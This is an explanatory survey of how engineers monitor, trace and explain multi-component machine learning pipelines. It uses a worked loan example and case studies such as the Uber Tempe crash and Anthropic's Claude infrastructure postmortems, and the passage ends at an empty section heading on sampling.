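# Monitoring and Explaining Whole Machine Learning Inference Pipelines

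## What an inference pipeline is, and what monitoring and explaining one means

An inference pipeline is the whole system that turns a live input into a decision or an answer. It consists of the code that cleans and transforms the data, one or more machine learning models, the rules that act on the models' outputs, and the software that serves it all. A bank that decides loan applications by computer runs one, as does a company whose chatbot looks up documents before it replies. Monitoring a pipeline means collecting and analysing data while it runs to learn whether it still works as intended. Explaining it means telling someone why it produced a particular output.

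The model is only one part of an inference pipeline. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a parameterised function learned from data. It takes numbers as input and returns a number or a category, using parameters set by training on past cases. The system around the model includes the data sources, the code that prepares the inputs, the servers, the application that uses the predictions, and the people who run the system and act on its output. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarises 2015 work by Sculley and colleagues, which showed that model code is a small fraction of a real machine learning system and that configuration, data collection, serving and monitoring make up most of the rest.

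A firm could in principle train a single model to make decisions directly from application forms. *SMACE* (Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why businesses combine models with explicit rules instead. First, policy changes quickly. After a bad quarter, a company can tighten a rule the same day, but a model that had learned the old policy would need retraining. Second, some conditions are strict, such as a legal minimum age, and a learned model represents them poorly.

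### A loan decision in five components

An invented loan decision can illustrate most of the ideas in this subject. Its chain of models follows one that Chen, Lundberg and Lee simulated in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), where a fraud score and a credit score feed into a bank's own model. The example also includes an age rule adapted from Lopardo and colleagues. Each component has its own input and output, and anything it passes to the next component is an intermediate output.

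| Component | Takes in | Hands on | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and encoding | The application form | A row of numbers in fixed units and codes | The bank |
| Fraud score | Identity and contact details | A score, higher for more suspicious cases | An outside vendor |
| Credit score | The applicant's borrowing record | A score, higher for safer borrowers | A credit bureau |
| Risk model | The row of numbers and both scores | An estimated probability of default | The bank |
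| Rules | Age, fraud score, estimated probability | Approval, refusal or referral to a person | The bank |

Suppose an applicant enters a monthly income of 3,000. The cleaning code converts it to 36,000 a year, turns "self-employed" into a numeric code and fills in a blank field with a typical value. The vendor and the bureau each return a score, and the risk model uses both scores as inputs alongside the income. Under its rules, the bank then refuses anyone under 21 and anyone whose fraud score exceeds a cut-off, regardless of the risk model's estimate. It approves the remaining applicants if their estimated risk is low and refuses them if it is high, and a loan officer reviews those in between.

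The two papers behind this example disagree about how common such chains are. Lopardo and colleagues leave out models that feed other models and think the remaining cases cover most real applications, while Chen and colleagues consider these chains increasingly common. In lending, at least, Chen and colleagues have the better case, because a bank that uses a bought credit score in its own risk model has already built such a chain.

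### Who asks what

The engineer who keeps the pipeline running wants to know whether it is still working and, if it isn't, what broke. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) divides the job into detecting a drop in quality, diagnosing which components have errors, and choosing a repair. Choosing is hard because several repairs may each recover some of the lost accuracy, at different costs.

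The applicant cares about one decision. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes a refused borrower who wants to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what could be changed to get a different one. The first and last questions need different answers, because a short credit history may account for most of a refusal, but the applicant can't lengthen it quickly. For an applicant who wants a different result, the useful answer is a counterfactual, which *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes as the smallest change to the application that would have flipped the result.

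An auditor asks similar questions about thousands of applicants at once: whether refusals are spread fairly across groups and whether they comply with the rules. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort the audience for explanations by what each group knows and wants. Developers know the technology well and the business less well, and the reverse is true of bankers and doctors, who use the outputs in their work. Auditors fall in between, and customers usually know little about either. In the loan example, the banker is the officer who receives the borderline cases and needs to see quickly why they are borderline.

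These interests can diverge, since a pipeline may pass every check the engineer runs in a week and still refuse an applicant that week because of a mistyped income. The applicant has the more formal claim to an answer, because anyone whose application a lender declines is entitled to an explanation. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), writing from within the US bank Wells Fargo, describe this entitlement in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. But Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) had found, in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, that most organisations using explanation methods at the time used them to help engineers debug models, and seldom to inform the people affected.

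### Labels, drift and silent failures

A label is the true outcome used to score a prediction. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid. The bank learns this only after months or years, and never learns it for applicants it refused. Klaise and colleagues note that online advertising yields labels almost at once, while labelling even a small sample of medical images takes specialists' time, and the specialists may disagree. Without labels, engineers cannot calculate accuracy on live cases, so they monitor the inputs and predictions instead.

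Monitoring mostly means watching for drift, a change over time in the distribution of inputs, intermediate outputs or outcomes. Shankar and Parameswaran illustrate drift with a pipeline that predicts whether a New York taxi rider will tip more than 20% of the fare. On New Year's Eve, an unusually large share of rides starts near Times Square, but any given kind of ride is as likely as before to earn a tip that large. They call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes but the distribution of the outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), does not. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, as when people take the same kinds of rides during a recession but tip less.

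The bank can notice one kind of drift sooner than the other. If an advertising campaign brings in many students, the change is visible in that day's application forms. If prices rise and households with the same income and debts start to fall behind on their loans, the forms may look the same as before, and the bank finds out only when repayments stop. Drift is not necessarily a fault. New Year's Eve causes drift every year, for example, and the taxi model may handle it well.

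A silent failure is a fault that worsens results without raising a software error. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, contrasts silent failures with loud ones, such as crashes, timeouts and server errors, which trigger alerts and so get fixed. In a silent failure, the server reports success and passes every standard health check, but the answer is wrong.

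Equifax, a US credit bureau, had a fault of this kind at the credit-score step. According to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, a code change to the company's model server introduced an error that lasted from 17 March to 8 April 2022. The CFPB (2025), the US consumer finance regulator, found that the error had led Equifax to give lenders inaccurate scores. A lender's software would ordinarily accept a miscalculated score, because it looks like any other number. CPA Practice Advisor's *CFPB Orders Equifax to Pay $15 Million Fine for Improper Investigations* reports that several hundred thousand consumers had wrong scores, while ConsumerAffairs (2026), in its report on a $100 million class-action settlement, says about 4 million people may have been affected.

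### Feature attribution and the baseline

In work on chains of models, the most common way to answer the applicant's "why" is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. The shares are meaningful only relative to a baseline, the reference case with which the explained case is compared. For example, "Your income counted against you" is incomplete without saying whose income the applicant's was compared with.

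Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison group can change an explanation. They trained a model to predict death within fifteen years from health-survey data, then explained a single prediction, for a 74-year-old man, using two comparison groups. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex dropped out, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more, because being active is more unusual among older men than in the general population. A bank explaining why it refused an applicant must likewise choose whether to compare that applicant with all applicants or only with those it approved.

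Researchers disagree on whether one baseline is enough. Nair and colleagues recommend a method called Baseline Shapley, which only requires running the model on chosen inputs. Chen and colleagues argue for averaging over many baselines because a single one introduces a bias. With an all-black picture as the baseline, an image classifier's black pixels received little credit even where they clearly mattered, but they received a good deal with 1,000 random training images as baselines. This is because an input that equals its baseline value gets a share of zero, since swapping one for the other changes nothing. Using a single reference applicant makes a refusal letter easy to follow, but the letter leaves out any trait the two people share.

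### The Shapley value

Both methods divide the credit by the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Let the players join one at a time, note how much the payoff rises when each one arrives, and average over every possible order of joining:

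$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{P}\left[\,v(S_i^P\cup\{i\})-v(S_i^P)\,\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of players, and *v* gives the payoff of any group of players. The sum runs over all *m*! orders *P*, and *S* with its two indices is the set of players who joined before player *i* in that order.

In a game with two players, the payoff is 0 with no players, 1 with only player one, 0 with only player two, and 2 with both. The players can join in two orders.

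| Order of joining | Player one adds | Player two adds |
|---|---|---|
| One, then two | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Two, then one | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 2, the whole payoff. Every such game has this property, called efficiency, which means that the shares sum to what all the players earn together minus the payoff when no one plays.

When this is applied to a model, the inputs are the players. The payoff of a group of inputs is the model's output for a spliced case, which takes those inputs from the refused applicant and the rest from the baseline. Suppose the baseline applicant has a 4% risk of default. Adding the refused applicant's missed payment raises the risk to 5%, adding only their high card balance leaves it at 4%, and adding both raises it to 6%. Subtracting 4 from each figure gives the game above, so the missed payment accounts for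 1.5 percentage points and the card balance for 0.5. The balance has no effect alone, but it gets a share because it increases the effect of the missed payment from 1 point to 2.

Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation because each additional input doubles the number of groups. Chen and colleagues' simulated loan chain has 22 inputs, which makes about 4.2 million spliced cases for every baseline. Methods that work on any model therefore estimate the shares from a sample, and the estimates vary from one run to the next. Faster methods use the structure of one type of model, such as a decision tree, but most of them need an added way to pass credit from one model to another. Without it, they would explain the loan decision only as "your credit score was low", from which the applicant would learn very little.

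### From single models to whole pipelines

After Sculley and colleagues' paper, much of the practical work still focused on monitoring a single deployed model. Klaise and colleagues, at the software company Seldon, described a typical arrangement in 2020. Separate detectors check a copy of each request and response for drift and outliers (single odd cases), and an explainer beside the model queries it with altered inputs. In 2021 Shankar and Parameswaran proposed tracing faults across all the components of a pipeline, and Chen and colleagues and Lopardo and colleagues published ways to explain decisions that depend on several models. Language models then made chains of models common. Prasad (2026), in *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems*, reports that one user request at the software company Salesforce may trigger three to five model calls. After an idle period, the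 slowest of three models took about 150 seconds to start, but the user waited about 180 seconds because the language model had to wait for a search model's result. Timing each model separately would not reveal the full wait.

The literature has grown along with the practice. Naveed and colleagues' review covers monitoring in live use, and its set of sources grows from 2 published by 2017 to 94 by 2026, of which 50 deal with generative AI. They divide a production system into five layers, though no source they found monitors all five:

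- The preprocessing layer covers everything that happens to the data before a model sees it. In the loan example this is the cleaning and encoding.
- The inference layer runs from the prepared input to the model's output, and the bank's risk model belongs here.
- The agentic layer exists only where a language model plans steps and calls tools. The loan pipeline has none, unless the bank adds an assistant that chases missing documents.
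- The serving infrastructure is the computers, storage and networks underneath, including the links to the vendor and the bureau.
- The application and business layer is where people and other software use the outputs. The bank's rules and its loan officer sit here.

The two scores the bank buys don't fit neatly into this scheme, because each is the output of an inference layer at another company but reaches the bank as a column of input data.

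## Why a pipeline can fail when every component looks sound

The bank in the loan example could test each of its five components, find every one within its limits, and still get many decisions wrong, partly because errors accumulate across components. Suppose each component handles 98% of cases correctly, the components err independently, and any single error spoils the decision. Then only 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of applications would come through without an error. This share falls as the chain gets longer. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) mentions Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that combines 18 models. In a single chain of 18 components, each 98% accurate, about 70% of cases would come through without an error.

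Assuming that the five components fail independently can overstate the pipeline's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Independence gives 90.4%, and the worst case, in which no two components fail on the same application, gives 90%. If all five failed on the same 2% of applications, the pipeline would be right 98% of the time. It is less safe to assume that any error spoils the decision, because some errors cancel each other out and others have no effect. For example, a bad risk estimate does no harm to a 19-year-old's application, because the age rule refuses it anyway.

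### Errors that cancel

Suppose a credit bureau's scores are all 10 points too high. The bank trained its risk model on those scores, so the model has in effect learned to subtract 10. An applicant who should have a 640 gets a 650, which the model treats as a 640. The bank approves the applicant because it requires the equivalent of a 635. Then the bureau fixes the error. The same applicant now gets a 640, the model treats it as a 630, and the bank refuses. Making the score more accurate has caused a wrong decision, even though the risk model hasn't changed.

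*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), the Google paper that first drew wide attention to such problems, warns about this kind of silent correction. It recommends keeping a frozen copy of the incoming signal and switching to the new version only after testing it. The copy goes stale in the meantime, and someone has to maintain several versions at once. Corrections can also backfire less predictably. Kästner and colleagues describe an image-captioning experiment in which a perfect list of the objects in a photograph produced a worse caption.

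Engineers sometimes build this kind of compensation on purpose. Suppose the bank's risk model overstates the default risk of self-employed applicants by 3 percentage points. Retraining it is slow, so a team adds a small second model that subtracts 3 points from the estimates for these applicants. Another team later notices that the corrected estimates for farmers are 1 point too low, and adds a third model that raises those estimates by 1 point. Sculley and colleagues call such a stack of models a correction cascade.

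Now somebody improves the original model so that its estimates for self-employed applicants are correct. Both corrections still run, so the final estimate is 3 points too low for most self-employed applicants and 2 points too low for farmers. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock" because a team can't improve its own model without making the whole system worse. They suggest giving the original model the extra inputs it needs to tell the cases apart, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model, both of which are easier before the third model exists.

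### Changes that spread

Even without deliberate corrections, the weight a learned model puts on one input depends on the others. For example, the weight on income depends on what the credit score already covers. If the bureau stops counting medical debts, the model may shift weight from the score to income when the bank retrains it, and a small error in the income field that used to be harmless starts to matter. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which they apply to training settings and data selection as well as to inputs.

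One might hope to escape by keeping models separate and combining only their outputs, but that creates a dependency too. Suppose the bank averages scores from two bureaus. If their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the error of the average has standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If both bureaus' scores are typically off by 10 points and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the two scores is typically off by 7.1 points, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose one bureau then cuts its error to 8 points by buying data that the other already uses, and the correlation rises to 0.8. The average is now typically off by 8.5 points, so the bank's decisions get worse even though that bureau's score became more accurate.

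A change can also affect systems that read a model's output without its owner's knowledge, often from a log file. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers. Suppose the bank's debt-collection team reads the vendor's fraud scores this way and flags every customer above 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. The vendor then moves to a scale of 0 to 1,000. The lending team raises its cut-off to 700 and sees no difference, but the collection team's script still uses 70, which corresponds to 7 on the old scale. If scores are spread evenly, the script goes from flagging 30% of customers to flagging 93%.

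In ordinary software, compilers and linkers can list which pieces of code depend on which. Comparable tools for data were rare when Sculley and colleagues wrote, and they recommended restricting access so that each new user of the data has to request it. They also describe a system that keeps both old and new product numbers as inputs to ease a changeover. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers while the model still relies on them for some products.

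Some dependencies in a pipeline pass through the outside world, because the pipeline's decisions affect the data it is later trained on. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated default risk exceeds 10%, and its model estimates 5% for one group of 1,000 applicants and 12% for another group of the same size. The true rate is 8% in both. The bank lends to the first group, about 80 borrowers default, and retraining corrects the estimate to 8%. The bank refuses everyone in the second group, so it gets no repayment records for them and the estimate stays at 12%. Retraining therefore corrects only the errors that lead to approval.

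That is a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences its own future training data. Sculley and colleagues suggest some randomisation, which here would mean lending to a few applicants the model would refuse. They consider hidden loops harder to deal with. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. A change to either affects what visitors click on, and so what both systems learn. The two systems may even belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' trading models react to each other's trades.

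### Testing parts that have no specification

Software engineers have long been able to build large systems from parts because they can specify what each part must do. In Kästner and colleagues' example of tax software, one component computes adjusted gross income, another computes deductions, and a third writes the return. For any input, each output is either right or wrong. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income component. Fixing one fault may expose another that the first had hidden, but it never makes a correct system incorrect.

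A learned model has no such specification. People use machine learning when they can't write down the rule, such as what makes a good caption for a photograph, and they expect some wrong answers. They measure a model's average accuracy on a sample of cases, but Kästner and colleagues point out that averages don't combine the way specifications do.

A model's accuracy depends on the mix of cases it receives, and another component can change that mix. Suppose the bank's risk model is right for 99% of ordinary applicants and 79% of unusual ones, and unusual applicants make up 5% of the test sample. Its accuracy on the test is 98%. The bank then adds a rule that approves the most straightforward applications before they reach the model. Half of the remaining applications are unusual, so the model's accuracy on them is 89%, even though the model hasn't changed and the new rule may work perfectly.

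Kästner and colleagues don't think this makes machine learning fundamentally different from other software. Most software also has informal or incomplete specifications, and parts that work alone can clash when combined. Two WordPress plugins, one that inserts the weather and one that turns punctuation into smileys, may both rewrite the same few characters of a blog post. In a smart home, the heater, the ceiling fan and the window controller affect each other through the air in the room. Engineers still divide such systems into parts because nobody can think about the whole at once, and this usually works well enough.

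They advise testing the assembled system and deciding in advance what happens when components disagree. For example, if several components of a self-driving car propose different speeds, the car can use the lowest. They also note that dividing a machine learning problem into several models is optional, since some teams train a single model to go from camera images to steering angles. This removes the connections between models, but also the intermediate outputs that an engineer could inspect.

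### Fair components in an unfair pipeline

Fairness between groups can be defined exactly, but checking it component by component doesn't work in general, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition*. In one of their examples, half of group A is highly qualified and always passes a check, while the other half has low qualifications and passes with probability 50%. Everyone in group B has medium qualifications and passes with probability 75%. Both groups pass at a rate of 75%, so the check is fair by the common test of equal pass rates.

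Dwork and Ilvento consider someone who applies twice and needs only one acceptance, but an applicant in the loan pipeline must pass both the fraud check and the risk check. The table shows both cases, assuming that each person's two results are independent of each other.

| Applicants | Pass one check | Pass at least one of two | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high qualification | 100% | 100% | 100% |
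| Group A, low qualification | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Group A overall | 75% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Group B | 75% | 93.75% | 56.25% |

Group B does better when passing one check is enough and worse when passing both is required. An auditor who tested each check separately would find no gap between the groups in either.

Dwork and Ilvento treat the "at least one" case as something of a technicality, because it brings individuals closer together while the group averages move apart. The best- and worst-qualified applicants start 50 points apart and end 25 points apart. The gap between groups is harder to dismiss when applicants must pass both checks, because the same two applicants then end 75 points apart. The pipeline now magnifies differences between individuals too, which matters under the stricter standard that similar people should have similar chances.

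Unfairness can also come from competition between components that serve different purposes. In Dwork and Ilvento's main example, an employer and a seller of household goods compete for the only advertising slot on a page. Suppose the employer bids for two equally qualified people with probability 50% each. The seller bids for one of them with probability 80% and for the other with probability 20%, and wins whenever both bid. The first person sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the second 40%, even though the employer treated them identically.

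The employer may not be able to find the cause. If the seller is targeting new mothers, the employer might notice that too few women see its advertisement and respond by bidding more for women in general. The numbers of men and women who see it then even out, but the extra advertisements go to women without small children. The employer probably has no data on who is a parent, and may not be allowed to collect any.

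Dwork and Ilvento repair the single-slot case by choosing one advertiser at random and then running only that advertiser's fair selection. This works without changing either component, but it shows fewer advertisements. They also prove that components which look unfair can form a fair system. An auditor who tests only the components can therefore wrongly conclude that a system is fair or that it is unfair. The auditor needs to measure the outcome that matters to people, such as whether they got the loan.

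### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what each part of the software did. The car was in the right-hand lane, doing about 45 mph, and the woman was crossing from the left. The table is based on the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

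| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

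The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it had no record of which way the object was moving. It then either treated the object as stationary or, once the new classification had lasted long enough, assumed the object would follow its lane like traffic. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction put the woman in front of the car, although her successive positions showed her walking towards the car's lane.

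The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had also made it hold back emergency braking for one second, to avoid violent braking over false alarms, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

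When the radar first detected the woman, the car was about 110 metres from the point of impact. At that speed, it could stop in a little over 40 metres within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. A correct prediction as late as two and a half seconds before impact would have let it stop in time.

Each of these rules has a sensible purpose on its own. An object that turns out to be a bicycle may well move differently from a car, and a test vehicle that brakes hard for objects that aren't there is dangerous too. Their combination caused the harm because unstable classification kept erasing the evidence of movement until only the emergency rules were left, and those rules relied on a person to step in. According to the NTSB, the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

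The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of sound parts forming an unsound whole. The classifier performed badly, and the operator meant to supervise it was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact. It also criticised Uber for cutting the crew from two operators to one and for switching off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber switched off the braking because Volvo's radars could have interfered with its own sensors, so the removal of this safeguard was itself a problem of fitting components together.

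Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told investigators the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but it is consistent with the distances.

### Two years of faults around Claude

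The AI company Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of how faults in the systems around its Claude language models made their answers worse. One of them, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), covers August and early September 2025, when three faults overlapped.

From 5 August, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

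Another fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and picks each token based on its probability. The wrong setting occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The remaining fault is the closest real counterpart to the miscalibrated credit score. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some combinations of settings it returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a different symptom, an occasional missing token, which unintentionally hid this fault too. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause of the missing tokens and removed the workaround, and the hidden fault began to affect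 users. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some requests to two other models. The company does not say what share of requests this fault or the stray characters affected.

Anthropic ran evaluations throughout, but they missed these faults. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still pass. The routing fault would also have been hard to see in an average score. Suppose a misrouted request succeeds 70% of the time instead of 90%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1 point. Even if 16% were misrouted, the average would fall by only 3.2 points. An evaluation can detect a routing fault only if its questions are routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since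 promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Engineers also had trouble tracing complaints to their causes. Privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not reported, and each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

A unit test, which checks one piece of code alone, could easily have missed the fault in the step that finds the most probable tokens, because the fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. Hearn still has a point, because the step has an exact specification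 that a test could check the result against.

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dates from April 2026. This time the models and the servers running them were fine, and the trouble came from three changes to the software around them:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
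- On 26 March it began to delete the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The deletion should have happened once, when the user came back. Because of a bug it happened at every later turn, so Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

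Testing a whole pipeline helps only if the test includes the conditions that cause the failure. Anthropic traces the deletion bug to the interaction between Claude Code's handling of context, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and daily use within the company. It appeared only after an hour of idleness, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

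According to InfoQ (2026), internal evaluations and staff use revealed none of the three problems. That is slightly too harsh about the reasoning setting, since Anthropic's tests had shown somewhat lower intelligence at medium effort and the company judged that the time saved was worth it. The tests did not predict how much users would mind. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

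### How often the joints fail

Individual cases can't show how common such failures are. The most direct attempt to count them is Paul and Nandy's *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which sorts 150 incidents in systems built from several AI components into 23 failure modes under five headings.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Most frequent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Outdated or mismatched document index |
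| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented answers from irrelevant material |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | One slow tool holding up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Data types changing between components |

For example, one company's system answered questions by fetching documents and passing them to a language model. It found relevant documents by converting both documents and questions into lists of numbers and looking for close matches. Then a scheduled job converted the documents with a new model, while questions still went through the old one. The two sets of numbers were no longer comparable, and average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. But the search component still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model still wrote fluent answers. Nobody investigated for nine days, until a user complained.

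Paul and Nandy classify 51% of their incidents as silent failures like this one. On average, silent failures took 4.2 days to detect and crashes took 12 minutes. In 34% of incidents, a fault grew as it passed through later components.

There is little reason to think these percentages hold for AI systems in general. Ninety-seven of the incidents come from public reports on 12 open-source projects, mostly in the communities around LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building applications on language models. The other 53 come from anonymised reports by a small number of companies, so outsiders can't check them. To be included, an incident needed a documented cause and had to have affected users or alerted the engineers on call. The collection therefore leaves out faults that nobody noticed or could explain, which suggests that the true share of silent failures is higher than 51% and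 the true delay is longer than 4.2 days.

At least one of the anecdotes can't be correct as described. Paul and Nandy describe a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between two programming languages. They say the change made a test for exact equality fail, which caused the system to drop 23% of its results. But both languages use the standard double-precision format, which stores those two numerals as the same number, so the test would have succeeded. Either something else went wrong in that system or the report was inaccurate.

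The categories and the accompanying experiments are more useful than the counts. Paul and Nandy built a six-component system and introduced one fault for each of their 23 failure modes, running each scenario 100 times with and without various protections. Without protection, a fault reached 3.8 components on average. A circuit breaker, which cuts off a component after repeated failures and supplies a prepared fallback, reduced that to 0.4. Quality checks on what one component passes to the next caught 73% of the silent failures and typically added 120 milliseconds per request. The protections were tested in a single system, against faults from the same list that had inspired them, so they are likely to work less well in a company's own pipeline.

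## Recording what happened to each request

When a pipeline gives a wrong answer without raising an error, engineers need to know what each component received and what it passed on. They can rarely work this out afterwards, so the pipeline has to record it while it runs. This record is usually a trace, which links every step that one request went through. Each step is recorded as a span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes a widely used standard for traces, gives each span a name, a start time, an end time and a list of attributes, which are labelled facts about the step. Engineers can store a component's input, output and version in these attributes.

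The table shows what a trace might contain for one application to the bank in the loan example. Times are in milliseconds.

| Span | Starts at | Takes | Input | Output | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decision (root) | 0 | 1,255 | Application form | Refusal | Release 31 |
| Cleaning and encoding | 0 | 10 | Monthly income 3,000; years at address blank | Annual income 36,000; years at address 4 | Code 5.2 |
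| Fraud score | 10 | 300 | Name, address, phone number | 22 out of 100 | Unknown |
| Credit score | 10 | 1,200 | Name, date of birth | 640 | Unknown |
| Risk model | 1,210 | 40 | Cleaned row, both scores | 11% risk of default | Model 14 |
| Rules | 1,250 | 5 | Age 34, fraud score 22, risk 11% | Refusal; the rule "refuse if risk exceeds 10%" fired | Rule set 9 |

The root span covers the whole request, and the other five are its children. Their times add up to 1,555 milliseconds, but the applicant waited only 1,255 because the bank requested both scores at once. A faster fraud vendor would save no time. The trace also shows that the cleaning code made up the four years at the current address. It doesn't show the borrowing record behind the 640, which stayed at the credit bureau.

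A trace covers a single request, so it shows that model 14 estimated the risk but not how the bank made model 14. That information is in the lineage, the record of which data, code and model versions produced an output. Suppose an old version of the cleaning code did not convert monthly incomes to annual ones, and the bank trained model 14 on the resulting data. The live trace would look normal, and only the lineage would connect today's refusal with the old code.

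For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in Europe who had put machine learning into live use. One kept records of "which data inputs produced which predictions" to investigate odd outputs later. Another described a change to a database query that developers deliberately didn't mention to the operations team, to save time on coordination. The change degraded the model without stopping the pipeline, and the interviewee put the potential damage at close to millions of euros. A lineage record would at least have listed the new query.

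### How separate spans become one trace

The components often run as separate programs on separate machines. When an application arrives, the bank's software creates a trace ID that every span for that application carries. Each span also gets its own ID and stores its parent's ID. According to Dash0, a company that sells monitoring software, a trace ID is 16 bytes and a span ID is 8.

Suppose the risk model has its own server. Before calling it, the main program writes the trace ID and its own span ID into the request's headers, the lines of metadata sent with a web request. The server opens a new span, copies the trace ID into it and records the main program's span ID as the parent. Both programs later send their finished spans to a central store, in any order. The store groups the spans by trace ID and uses the parent IDs to rebuild the tree. OpenTelemetry's *Data sources* describes the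 same handover for programs that communicate by messages, which carry the IDs in their envelopes.

If a program in the middle drops the header, the risk server has no trace ID to copy and starts a new trace. The store then holds the refusal and the risk estimate in separate traces, so the bank can't match the estimate to the applicant it refused. The bank can also lose detail when it calls another company. It can send its trace ID to the bureau, but unless the bureau shares its spans, the bank sees only a single call and how long it took.

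Engineers also have to decide where a span begins and ends. Suppose the bureau's 1,200 milliseconds included a failed attempt of 900 milliseconds and a successful one of 300. A span around only the second attempt would record the bureau's response time as 300 milliseconds. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns of this mistake in calls to language models and recommends one span for the whole operation, including automatic retries.

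### What sampling loses

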